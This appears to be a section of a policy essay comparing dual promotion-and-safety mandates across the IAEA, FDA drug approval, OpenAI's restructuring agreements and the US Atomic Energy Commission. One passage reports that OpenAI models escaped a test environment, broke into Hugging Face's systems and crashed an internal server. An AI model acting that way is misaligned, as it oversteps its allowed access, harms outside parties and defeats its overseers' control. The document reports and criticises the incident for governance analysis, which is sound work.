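A single agency may also do both jobs better because each job needs information or decisions from the other. The US Federal Reserve, for example, sets interest rates and supervises banks. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes a congressional hearing in March 2010 on whether it should keep both roles after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, emphasised its expertise in overseeing large banks. Defenders added that dealing with banks gave it data for setting interest rates and helped it decide when to lend in an emergency. Opponents feared it would use monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as their supervisor. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but gave consumer protection to a new bureau.

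Carrigan later modeled the choice formally in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). Staff at an agency with competing missions are unsure which goal matters more, a problem he calls priority goal ambiguity, and this damages performance. Splitting the agency removes the ambiguity, but the tasks behind the two goals may need coordination, which is harder between separate agencies. Carrigan shows that combining the missions can be better despite the ambiguity. As in Biber's account of federal agencies, none of this requires capture or bad faith.

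Combining the two functions in one agency works better than separating them only when poor coordination would do more harm than ambiguity. An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Carrigan's model, illustrates this tradeoff. Suppose two separate agencies each handle 90% of their cases well when their work does not overlap. When a case requires them to coordinate, they do so only 60% of the time, so their success rate on those cases falls to 54%. A merged agency always coordinates, but confusion about priorities limits its success rate to 75% for both kinds of case.

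| Share of cases needing coordination | Separate agencies | Merged agency, mild ambiguity | Merged agency, severe ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 25% | 81% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% | 60% |
| 75% | 63% | 75% | 60% |
| 100% | 54% | 75% | 60% |

Merging becomes the better choice once about 42% of cases need coordination if ambiguity is mild, but the share has to reach about 83% if ambiguity is severe enough to lower the merged agency's success rate to 60%. This may help explain one of Carrigan's less obvious conclusions, that coordination becomes more important as ambiguity becomes more damaging, since a merger then takes a greater need for coordination to justify.

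Carrigan also finds that uncertainty about priorities can help. An agency that is confidently wrong about which goal its political overseers value more will put most of its effort into the less valued goal, while an agency with doubts will divide its effort and neglect the one they value more to a lesser degree. This qualifies the common advice to give every agency one clear mission, though better communication with Congress would be a more sensible remedy than deliberately confusing an agency's staff.

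Coordinating work on benefits and risks matters more in some AI decisions than in others. The tests that show whether a model can break into computers also show whether it can help defend them, and the people who run those tests are well placed to advise on both. Choosing which medical charities should get free access to a model has much less to do with testing it for dangerous abilities, so a company could give that job to another team and lose little.

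The objection to this argument comes partly from Carrigan's own evidence. Close contact between the two sides of an agency lets them share useful information, but it can also expose one side to pressure on the other. His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. According to a GW Regulatory Studies Center review of his later book, the Service's safety staff worked closely with the staff who leased federal property to oil companies. When political and public pressure to drill increased, that link made it easier for the pressure to affect oversight.

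An agency can put its two missions in separate offices to protect its safety staff, but Carrigan warns that internal walls also make it harder to gain the benefits of close contact. Revenue collection at the Service was deliberately kept apart from safety regulation, and the two sides then failed to coordinate, which hurt revenue collection most. Anyone who defends a joint mandate as a way to improve coordination should therefore name the tasks that depend on each other and explain why two bodies could not simply exchange the information.

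### Promotion as payment for participation: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Nobody can force a sovereign state to accept inspectors, but other states can offer it something in return. In the nuclear field, governments first proposed controls. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but it failed after the Soviet Union vetoed an American plan to limit the development of nuclear weapons and technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would share civilian nuclear technology. That led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 with a mission to promote nuclear technology and guard against its military use.

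Article II of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Statute requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The agency must also ensure, so far as it is able, that the assistance it provides does not further any military purpose. The article lists the promotion duty first, qualifies only the risk duty with "so far as it is able", and includes no rule for cases where the two conflict.

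The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made the exchange more explicit. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes this as a system of rewards and benefits for states that forgo nuclear weapons. Supporters of weighing benefits and risks together can argue that far fewer states might have accepted inspections without the promised benefits.

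A reward can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Training and equipment for a civilian nuclear programme may also help a state that wants a bomb. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) statistically examined the link between the IAEA's technical cooperation programme and states' decisions since 1972 to pursue nuclear weapons. It found that states which received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann had reported a similar link in 2009 for cooperation agreements between governments.

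This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. A government that already hopes to build weapons has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the correlation could partly reflect who applies for aid. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but nobody can observe a government's private intentions before it acts. The bargain was meant to persuade states to forgo weapons in return for help, and the study also cannot show how many did so for that reason.

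Other research points in the opposite direction, although it addresses slightly different questions. Hymans (2011), writing before Brown and Kaplow, argued that civil nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" developing countries' capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* examines energy programmes as a whole and argues that, although they give states useful technical skills, they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. It attributes these restraints largely to policies governments adopted because they feared civilian programmes would spread weapons. If that is right, promotion was safer than critics feared partly because others worked hard to control it. An AI agency that copied the promotion without the controls could not expect the same result.

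The promise of benefits can induce states to accept controls only if states that refuse them don't receive the benefits. The IAEA has not enforced that condition consistently. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists aid that the IAEA gave between 1997 and 2007 to countries outside the treaty, and aid it gave in 2007 to states without comprehensive safeguards agreements in force.

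Withholding aid has been contentious because many recipients regard the aid as a right. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* recounts that when the IAEA's board restricted help to Iran, developing countries including Cuba, Indonesia and Syria complained that others were using the programme as a political tool. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation. Both sides can cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which grants the right only in conformity with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons.

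The double mission may also slow the agency's own safety work. Roberts, in *Can IAEA safeguards work if nuclear power grows*, argues that conflicting goals sometimes delay the agency in adopting better inspection tools, and that nobody has settled whether assistance, safeguards or safety should take priority. This is the ambiguity in Carrigan's model, and the agency's members disagree about how to resolve it.

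*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) draws lessons for AI from the IAEA's history and cites Brown and Kaplow's study. One lesson from that study is to choose the reward carefully. It linked fuel-cycle aid to weapons, but the IAEA also helps countries with medicine and agriculture, where the technology is much less useful for making a bomb. AI is harder to divide this way because the same general-purpose model can help fight crop disease and carry out cyberattacks. An international AI body could still offer remote access to a model, which the provider could monitor and cut off. Handing over the model's weights would be riskier because nobody can take back a copy.

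Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, are more enthusiastic about the IAEA as a model. They credit its success to political independence, legitimacy and technical skill, and they want an AI organisation that would similarly combine safeguards with practical help for governments and industry. As evidence of the agency's independence, they cite its then head, Mohamed ElBaradei, who contradicted the United States in 2003 by telling the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The agency's promotional mission evidently did not stop it from resisting its most powerful member. The episode is less informative about whether the agency can withhold help from countries that want it, which is where promotion and control conflict.

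The argument from participation is strongest for international bodies, because states can stay out. It is much weaker for a domestic law, which binds companies whether or not they consent, or for a company's own safety policy. A voluntary code falls in between, since a developer can decline to sign. But even then, the organisers could offer the inducement in a separate agreement, conditional on the developer meeting its risk obligations, without changing the rules for judging risk.

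## The case for combining them with safety decided first

Supporters of a third position accept benefit clauses but want safety decided before benefits are considered. They think the form of a clause matters more than its presence, because an exception to a safety test can get a dangerous model released, while a promise of free access for disease researchers cannot. Five devices are meant to keep the useful kind of clause and block the harmful kind. An instrument can adopt some without the others, and each has a drawback.

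### A limit that benefits cannot override

Under a limit-first rule, large claimed benefits cannot justify approving a dangerous product, such as model B in the three-model example. To apply the rule, someone has to turn the limit into criteria that engineers can test.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to decide safety first. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then picks a measure of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and a measure of protection, such as the share of attacks its safeguards stop. The tolerance and the danger score determine how much protection the model needs. If the developer can't provide that protection, it stops development until it can.

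Suppose the tolerated chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 a year, and a model without safeguards would carry a one in 100 chance. The safeguards must then cut that risk by 99%. If the next model carries a one in 20 chance, they must cut it by 99.8%. A developer whose safeguards still cut it by only 99% would be running five times the permitted risk and would have to wait.

The rule gives up the benefits of everything above the limit, and how well it protects people depends on where the limit is set. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues use a one in 10 million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Neither figure is a recommendation, and they concern different harms, but a developer left to choose its own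 limit could pick a very lenient one. Campos and colleagues would rather have regulators set the limit through a democratic process. They add that developers already choose one implicitly when they decide which safeguards to build, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is.

### Different people for risk and benefit

To guard against dilution of its safety limit, an organisation can have one group decide whether each product is within the limit, without hearing about its benefits, and a second group choose among the products that pass. The second group must not be able to overrule the first.

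Campos and colleagues propose a similar division within a company, although every role in it concerns risk. A named person owns each risk, the board oversees how senior managers handle it, and an audit team insulated from peer pressure can challenge their decisions.

This arrangement loses some of the shared knowledge that Carrigan values, and a group accountable only for harm may reject too many products. A published limit reduces needless refusals because the group must approve any product that meets it and explain any refusal.

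### Proof from whoever claims the benefit

Buhl and colleagues study safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. They could likewise disregard a claimed benefit until the developer provides evidence for it. That would make it harder for developers to use claimed benefits to excuse risks.

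This device most disadvantages benefits that are real but hard to prove in advance. A developer could show within weeks that a model saves accountants time, but not that it will help a physicist find a new theory, which might be worth far more. Gathering the evidence also costs money, although Buhl and colleagues expect that companies that can afford to build frontier models can also afford safety cases.

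### Outside review of benefit claims

Developers have an interest in how their evidence is judged, so an independent reviewer usually examines a safety case before anyone makes a decision. Critics of safety cases think this review can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Reviewers must rely on their own judgement, so a weak case will sometimes pass, and regulators may come to depend on the industry for information about it.

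Benefit claims would raise the same problems but need different reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI began a programme in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its work from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Those are questions about risk, whereas checking a claim that a model will shorten hospital stays would require knowledge of hospitals.

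### Separate documents for separate duties

A company can accept both duties but set them out in separate documents, which gives it the clearer safety obligations that supporters of separation want. The safety document needs a sentence giving it priority if the two conflict, and it should still count reductions in harm, such as the software repairs in Project Glasswing.

The drawback is that executives who can't mention benefits in a safety document will still think about them, and may weigh them against risks in meetings that leave no public record.

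### Drug approval in the United States

US drug approval combines several of these devices, and their drawbacks have become clear over decades of debate. Since 1938, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress imposed this requirement after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, Congress also required companies to show that their drugs work.

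The burden of proof falls on the sponsor, the company seeking approval. It usually tests a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands. In the final stage, researchers typically assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. FDA staff examine the results and sometimes consult a committee of outside experts, whose advice is not binding.

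The same agency then weighs benefit against risk for each drug. It may approve a chemotherapy drug that kills some patients because the cancer would kill more, but it would refuse a headache pill with the same death rate. Drug approval is therefore a balancing test with a strict burden of proof, without the fixed limit on risk that the middle position would put first.

Under a 2012 law, the FDA uses a structured framework to record these judgements. The table shows the framework's four topics, with entries for a hypothetical cancer drug.

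| Topic | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Half of patients die within a year | The disease is very serious |
| Current treatments | The best existing drug adds about two months of life | Patients need something better |
| Benefit | Patients in a trial of 600 lived four months longer, but few were over 75 | The benefit is real, though less certain for older patients |
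| Risk and risk management | 2% of patients died of liver failure, and regular blood tests might catch it early | The risk is acceptable with blood tests and a warning on the label |

The framework is useful, even though it does not produce a score, because someone who disagrees with the decision can see which step to dispute. For example, a critic might accept every figure for the hypothetical drug but doubt that blood tests would prevent many of the deaths.

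The dispute over delay began soon after the 1962 law. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the law had more than halved the flow of new drugs, and that patients had lost more from missing treatments than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Defenders replied that the flow had begun to fall before 1962. In the 1980s people with AIDS, who had little time to wait for trials, protested that the FDA was too slow. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. The FDA also began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, with further trials to follow.

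Researchers disagree about how well the deadlines worked. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed its data. Both findings could be right, since deadlines might save more years of life than they take and still lead to some rushed approvals.

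Suppose an agency is considering a drug that will save 1,000 lives a year if it is sound, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of trials would reveal any flaw. On average, waiting would lose 900 lives and save 500, so the agency should approve the drug now. If the flaw would kill 20,000 people, waiting would save 2,000 lives on average, so the agency should wait.

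Now suppose an AI model would also save 1,000 lives a year, but might cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people, and that a year's work would remove the danger. Waiting a year would mean losing the roughly 1,000 people the model would have saved. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, waiting would save 10,000 lives on average, but if it is one in 100,000, waiting would save only 100. The right decision depends on which figure is correct, and no trial could settle that. When none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, but nobody can release a model 3,000 times and count the catastrophes.

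Consent is another difficulty. A patient who takes a risky cancer drug may benefit from it, and can refuse it after talking to a doctor. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. The FDA sometimes considers people other than patients, as with opioids that others may misuse, but most of its decisions concern risks and benefits to the same person. It also approves a drug for stated uses, whereas millions of people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

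The method suits AI products with a narrow medical purpose much better. The FDA had authorised over 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which urges governments to consider an approval system for frontier models too. Such a system could keep the FDA's burden of proof but drop its balancing test, requiring a developer to show that a model's risk is below a fixed limit.

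### OpenAI's restructuring agreements

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests beyond its shareholders'. The board of such a company normally decides how to weigh those interests, as The Fletcher School explains. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI accepted conditions that included a stricter rule for safety.

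Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company's directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The agreement also partly separates the people who decide on safety from the company's board, because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and its chair may not sit on that board. The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware obtained similar terms, and its attorney general wanted to keep the company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission.

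But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A director who argues that a month's delay would cost the company $2 billion breaks the rule, but one who argues that the same delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients does not. The rule excludes private gain but lets directors weigh the public benefits and risks of a release against each other under the mission, with no fixed limit. The committee can use its veto to be stricter than the company's thresholds, but the agreement does not set those thresholds.

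People also disagree about how far the mission covers safety. Delaware's announcement describes it as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its filings. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University told the magazine that, without an explicit reference to safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". OpenAI's description of the mission calls for advancing capability, safety and positive impact simultaneously, which gives directors no guidance when these goals conflict. Lévesque points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also describe their missions in terms of benefiting humanity, so the same problem could arise there.

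The agreement secures more if the mission includes OpenAI's charter, which the company must publish as the principles it will follow. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, values this commitment in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) because it shows that the mission may sometimes require OpenAI not to build something. The coalition notes that the commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

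Directors can avoid the mission-only rule if they classify a decision as commercial. Fortune (2026) found that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". A launch date, for example, is a business matter that also determines how much time testers have. The coalition adds that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, and it also worries about the nonprofit's finances. The nonprofit held 26% of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the shares' value rises tenfold within 15 years, which could give it a reason to favour speed.

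In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later Not For Private Gain (2026) published a critique that rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in June but advised that the tests did not have to stop, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests three days after the agents crashed an internal server. This is evidence of poor safety decisions but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule, because the rule concerns directors' reasons, and outsiders don't know those reasons or whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings.

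The committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. But the critique found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff. Most directors serve on both boards. In September, OpenAI added the safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone, making him one of two directors out of 11 who serve only on that board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review.

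OpenAI defended its response to the Hugging Face hack when California sued the company and its foundation in November. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri cited stronger safeguards and detailed technical and independent reports. His defense answers part of the criticism but doesn't explain how directors interpret the mission-only rule. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which a court can apply to what OpenAI said and did without deciding which interests its directors had in mind.

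### Four points of disagreement

The three positions differ first on whether a promotional duty in itself lowers safety effort. Supporters of separation expect it to, while those who want benefits and risks weighed together think the two kinds of work can help each other. Supporters of the middle position think the effect depends on whether the same people have both duties and whether one duty clearly comes first. Budgets and enforcement records from agencies with dual mandates could help settle this if researchers can separate the mandate's effect from that of industry pressure.

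Supporters of each position also expect different results when a legislature removes an agency's promotional duty. The agency might put more effort into safety again, or it might start refusing products that would have done more good than harm. Very little might change if the same officials still face the same companies and legislators. Supporters of the middle position expect a published limit to prevent the worst cases of both lax safety and excessive caution.

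It is unclear whether benefit clauses change AI developers' decisions at all, or only how those decisions are worded. Critics who fear that the clauses will be used to justify risky releases need to find a release that a risk-only policy would have stopped, and defenders need to find a useful release that such a policy would have wrongly blocked. Both are hard to establish from public documents because companies rarely publish the arguments they rejected.

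The last disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate benefits well enough to weigh them against a small chance of catastrophe. A balancing test depends on such estimates, and supporters of separation doubt they can be good enough. A limit-first rule needs them mainly when someone sets the limit.

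## The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

For twenty years the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation but not promotion. This history is relevant to whether a duty to promote lowers safety effort, and to what happens when a legislature removes that duty. But it is only one case, and the effect of the mandate is hard to isolate because energy prices, electricity demand and public attitudes to nuclear power all changed in the same decade.

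Much of the evidence comes from Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), which covers nuclear regulation from 1963 to 1971. Walker was the NRC's historian and had complete access to the relevant files. The NRC might have welcomed an unflattering account of its predecessor, but Walker says he had full independence.

### Duties in the Acts of 1946 and 1954

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress wanted atomic energy to improve public welfare and raise the standard of living "so far as practicable", subject to the "paramount objective" of national defence and security. The government owned all fissionable material and nearly everything else that mattered, so there was hardly a private industry to promote or regulate. The Atomic Energy Commission had to distribute enough fissionable material for widespread research but refuse it to anyone not equipped to follow its safety standards.

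Congress opened the field to private companies with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. One programme under the Act required the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in developing and using atomic energy for peaceful purposes, to the maximum extent consistent with national security and public health and safety.

On paper, then, safety came first, because the wording allows promotion only as far as safety permits. That is closer to a limit-first rule than to a duty of equal rank. But Congress left the limit itself to the AEC's five commissioners, who decided how much risk was consistent with public safety and also answered for the industry's growth. In the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, Congress put both aims in one sentence (reproduced on govinfo, the government's publishing site). It gave protecting the public and encouraging the industry as joint reasons for the government to pay some of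 the damages from a nuclear accident and to cap what companies owe.

### Staff, research money and Congress

Staffing figures suggest that safety work suffered. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as many cases. The main cause was probably the government-wide hiring restrictions under Presidents Johnson and Nixon rather than the AEC's promotional role. The AEC and its contractors laid off hundreds of people in operations and development but spared the regulatory staff, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asked Nixon for money to hire more regulators.

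The handling of safety research is better evidence of dilution. The regulators needed experimental results to judge reactor designs, but the Division of Reactor Development and Technology controlled the experiments. Its director, Milton Shaw, was also responsible for developing the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The commissioners and their overseers in Congress gave the breeder top priority. When the White House refused to increase the research budget, Shaw moved money to breeder safety from research on light-water reactors, the kind that utilities were building. Annual spending on light-water safety research fell from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The regulatory staff also asked for a study of designs that could withstand a melted core, but Shaw's division ignored the request.

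The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy added to the pressure. Its eighteen members, half from each house of Congress, were the AEC's only overseers, and Congress usually passed what they recommended. They wanted reactors built quickly. In 1962 they persuaded a reluctant White House to appoint their staff director, James Ramey, as an AEC commissioner. In 1971 Chet Holifield, who had chaired the committee, complained that licensing was "running wild" because the AEC gave opponents of new plants too much room to intervene. A regulator with no promotional duty would have faced the same demands from such a committee. The committee also strengthened regulation in some ways. It brought about the requirement for a public hearing on every construction permit, and in 1962 it got the AEC to add technical experts to the hearing panels.

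Scientists who raised doubts could damage their careers. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, later recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post in 1973. The AEC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had more freedom and regularly criticised the research programme.

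### The unpublished accident study

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, an estimate of the damage the worst reactor accident might do. Holifield's committee asked for an update in 1964, before Congress considered whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared the update, and Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, led the committee that supervised them.

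Brookhaven assumed that every safety system failed in a reactor much larger than the one in the 1957 study. By one estimate, such an accident could kill 45,000 people. It could also contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause up to $17 billion in damage. AEC officials hoped to offset these figures by showing that such an accident was extremely unlikely. But a contractor that examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation could say with 95% confidence only that the chance was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. Experts judged that it might be as low as one in a billion.

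Multiplying 45,000 deaths by a probability of one in 500 gives 90 expected deaths per reactor-year. A probability of one in a billion gives one expected death in about 22,000 reactor-years. These estimates of harm differ by a factor of two million, so nobody could have said whether the benefits of a reactor outweighed its risks.

The AEC did not want to publish the figures, which opponents such as the coal industry could use. It also did not want to look too reassuring, because Congress might then see no need for government insurance. Officials showed drafts to an industry committee, which urged them to withhold the results. Commissioner John Palfrey objected at first, saying the AEC would be arguing that the risk was "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for reactor manufacturers and operators to bear.

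In June 1965 the AEC sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, after Seaborg had shown Holifield a draft. The AEC wrote that major accidents had become less likely but could do more damage, and it gave no numbers. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When the campaigner David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey answered that no new report existed or was planned. Congress extended the Act for ten years.

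Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The dual mandate explains much of the AEC's conduct. Some of the strongest objections within the agency came from the division that developed reactors, and officials judged publication largely by how it would affect the industry's growth. An agency with only a safety mandate might also have hidden alarming figures to avoid a panic, but it would have had less reason to worry about orders for new plants.

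People outside the promotional staff also believed in nuclear power. Beck, a regulator, suggested obscuring the findings. William Cottrell, who coordinated safety research at Oak Ridge, warned Brookhaven that its study would hurt efforts to realise the benefits of nuclear science. In *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, a review of a history of nuclear risk, Hamblin (2023) observes that few people in the 1950s and 1960s wished to hamper nuclear power. A new agency staffed by the same people would probably have shared much of that outlook.

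### The Calvert Cliffs judgment

From January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC applied it narrowly. Its hearing boards could ignore environmental issues that nobody had raised. If the AEC had announced a hearing before March 1971, parties could not raise any environmental effects other than radiation. Where another agency had certified that a plant met its environmental standards, the boards could not examine the matter further. The AEC also put off considering changes to plants already under construction.

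Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules in court. In July 1971 a federal appeals court rejected all four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it.

The AEC had defended the March 1971 date partly by citing the country's need for electricity. The judges replied that fear of a power crisis must not create "a blackout of environmental consideration". The AEC was using a benefit of nuclear power to excuse postponing a legal duty, which comes close to using that benefit as cover. But electricity shortages were a real concern in some areas, and a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power could have worried about them too.

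The AEC also had a legal reason for its reluctance. It had long maintained that Congress had authorised it to regulate only radiation, and in 1969 another appeals court had agreed in a case about the warm water that reactors discharge. The Army Corps of Engineers also resisted the new law, and lost a case in 1971 over a dam in Arkansas. Like the AEC, the Corps was committed to getting things built, but it had no safety mandate to dilute. The judgment against the AEC is therefore weaker evidence against dual mandates than the accident study is.

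The court ordered the AEC to weigh environmental costs against economic and technical benefits in each case. This balancing test made the agency stricter because it had been leaving most of those costs out. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal, and in October 1971 he told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles. He changed the agency's approach under its existing mandate, which Congress did not revise until three years later.

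### The emergency cooling hearings

Reactor fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In the 1960s the AEC relied mainly on simplified computer models to predict whether such systems would work.

In November and December 1970, a contractor in Idaho ran four tests on a small, electrically heated model of a power reactor. High-pressure steam blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was crude, with a core nine inches long instead of 144 and one cooling loop where commercial plants had two to four. Still, the computer models had not predicted the result.

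Harold Price, the AEC's head of regulation, told the safeguards committee in March 1971 that his staff doubted they could vouch for the cooling systems in several plants awaiting permits or licences. The AEC tried to keep the results private. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), in June it issued interim criteria that every reactor in operation or up for licensing could meet. That month the AEC also stopped funding tests at Oak Ridge in which fuel rods swelled and ruptured at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. Cottrell, who had worried about bad publicity a few years earlier, protested: "We are astounded at your decision to discontinue this experimental work."

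Public hearings on the criteria ran, with breaks, from January 1972 to mid-1973 and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned experts from the AEC and the industry. Daniel Ford, an economist who helped lead its campaign, testified that the group had been astonished by how many people inside the nuclear community shared its doubts. At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and limited how much the metal could oxidise.

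The AEC turned out to be broadly right about the cooling systems. In December 1978, researchers cut off the coolant to a small working reactor built in Idaho for the purpose, and the emergency system performed better than the licensing models had predicted. But the AEC had issued licences for years before this evidence existed.

In 1967 the AEC planned to run the nuclear tests in 1971 and 1972, but the test reactor was late for several reasons. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly. A change in the aims of the experiments forced a redesign, and the AEC insisted on strict quality standards that slowed construction. White House budget limits and Shaw's preference for the breeder added to the delay. Of these causes, only the preference for the breeder clearly follows from combining promotion with safety research.

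The pressure to license plants quickly came largely from utilities, which lost millions of dollars for each month a finished reactor stood idle and would have pressed any regulator. The combined agency also deserves some credit for funding the tests that exposed the problem, since reactor manufacturers considered much of this research unnecessary and resisted paying more towards it. As Carrigan's argument about coordination would suggest, the regulators learned from having laboratories in the same agency, but they did not act openly on what they learned until outsiders forced a public hearing.

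### The split of 1974

Seaborg and Price remarked in 1970 that the AEC had been suggesting since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years". In the early years the main objection was that the country had too few nuclear experts to staff two agencies. In 1968 the AEC's lawyer, Joseph Hennessey, told the commissioners that a separate regulator would be more objective but would burden development programmes, duplicate administration and make informal consultation harder.

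The AEC tried to separate the work internally instead. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different site in 1963. It restricted private conversations between staff and commissioners about contested cases, gave outside members a majority on its licensing boards and created an appeal panel in 1969. These measures did little to improve its reputation. Price complained in 1971 that the public regarded all of them as part of the effort to promote nuclear power.

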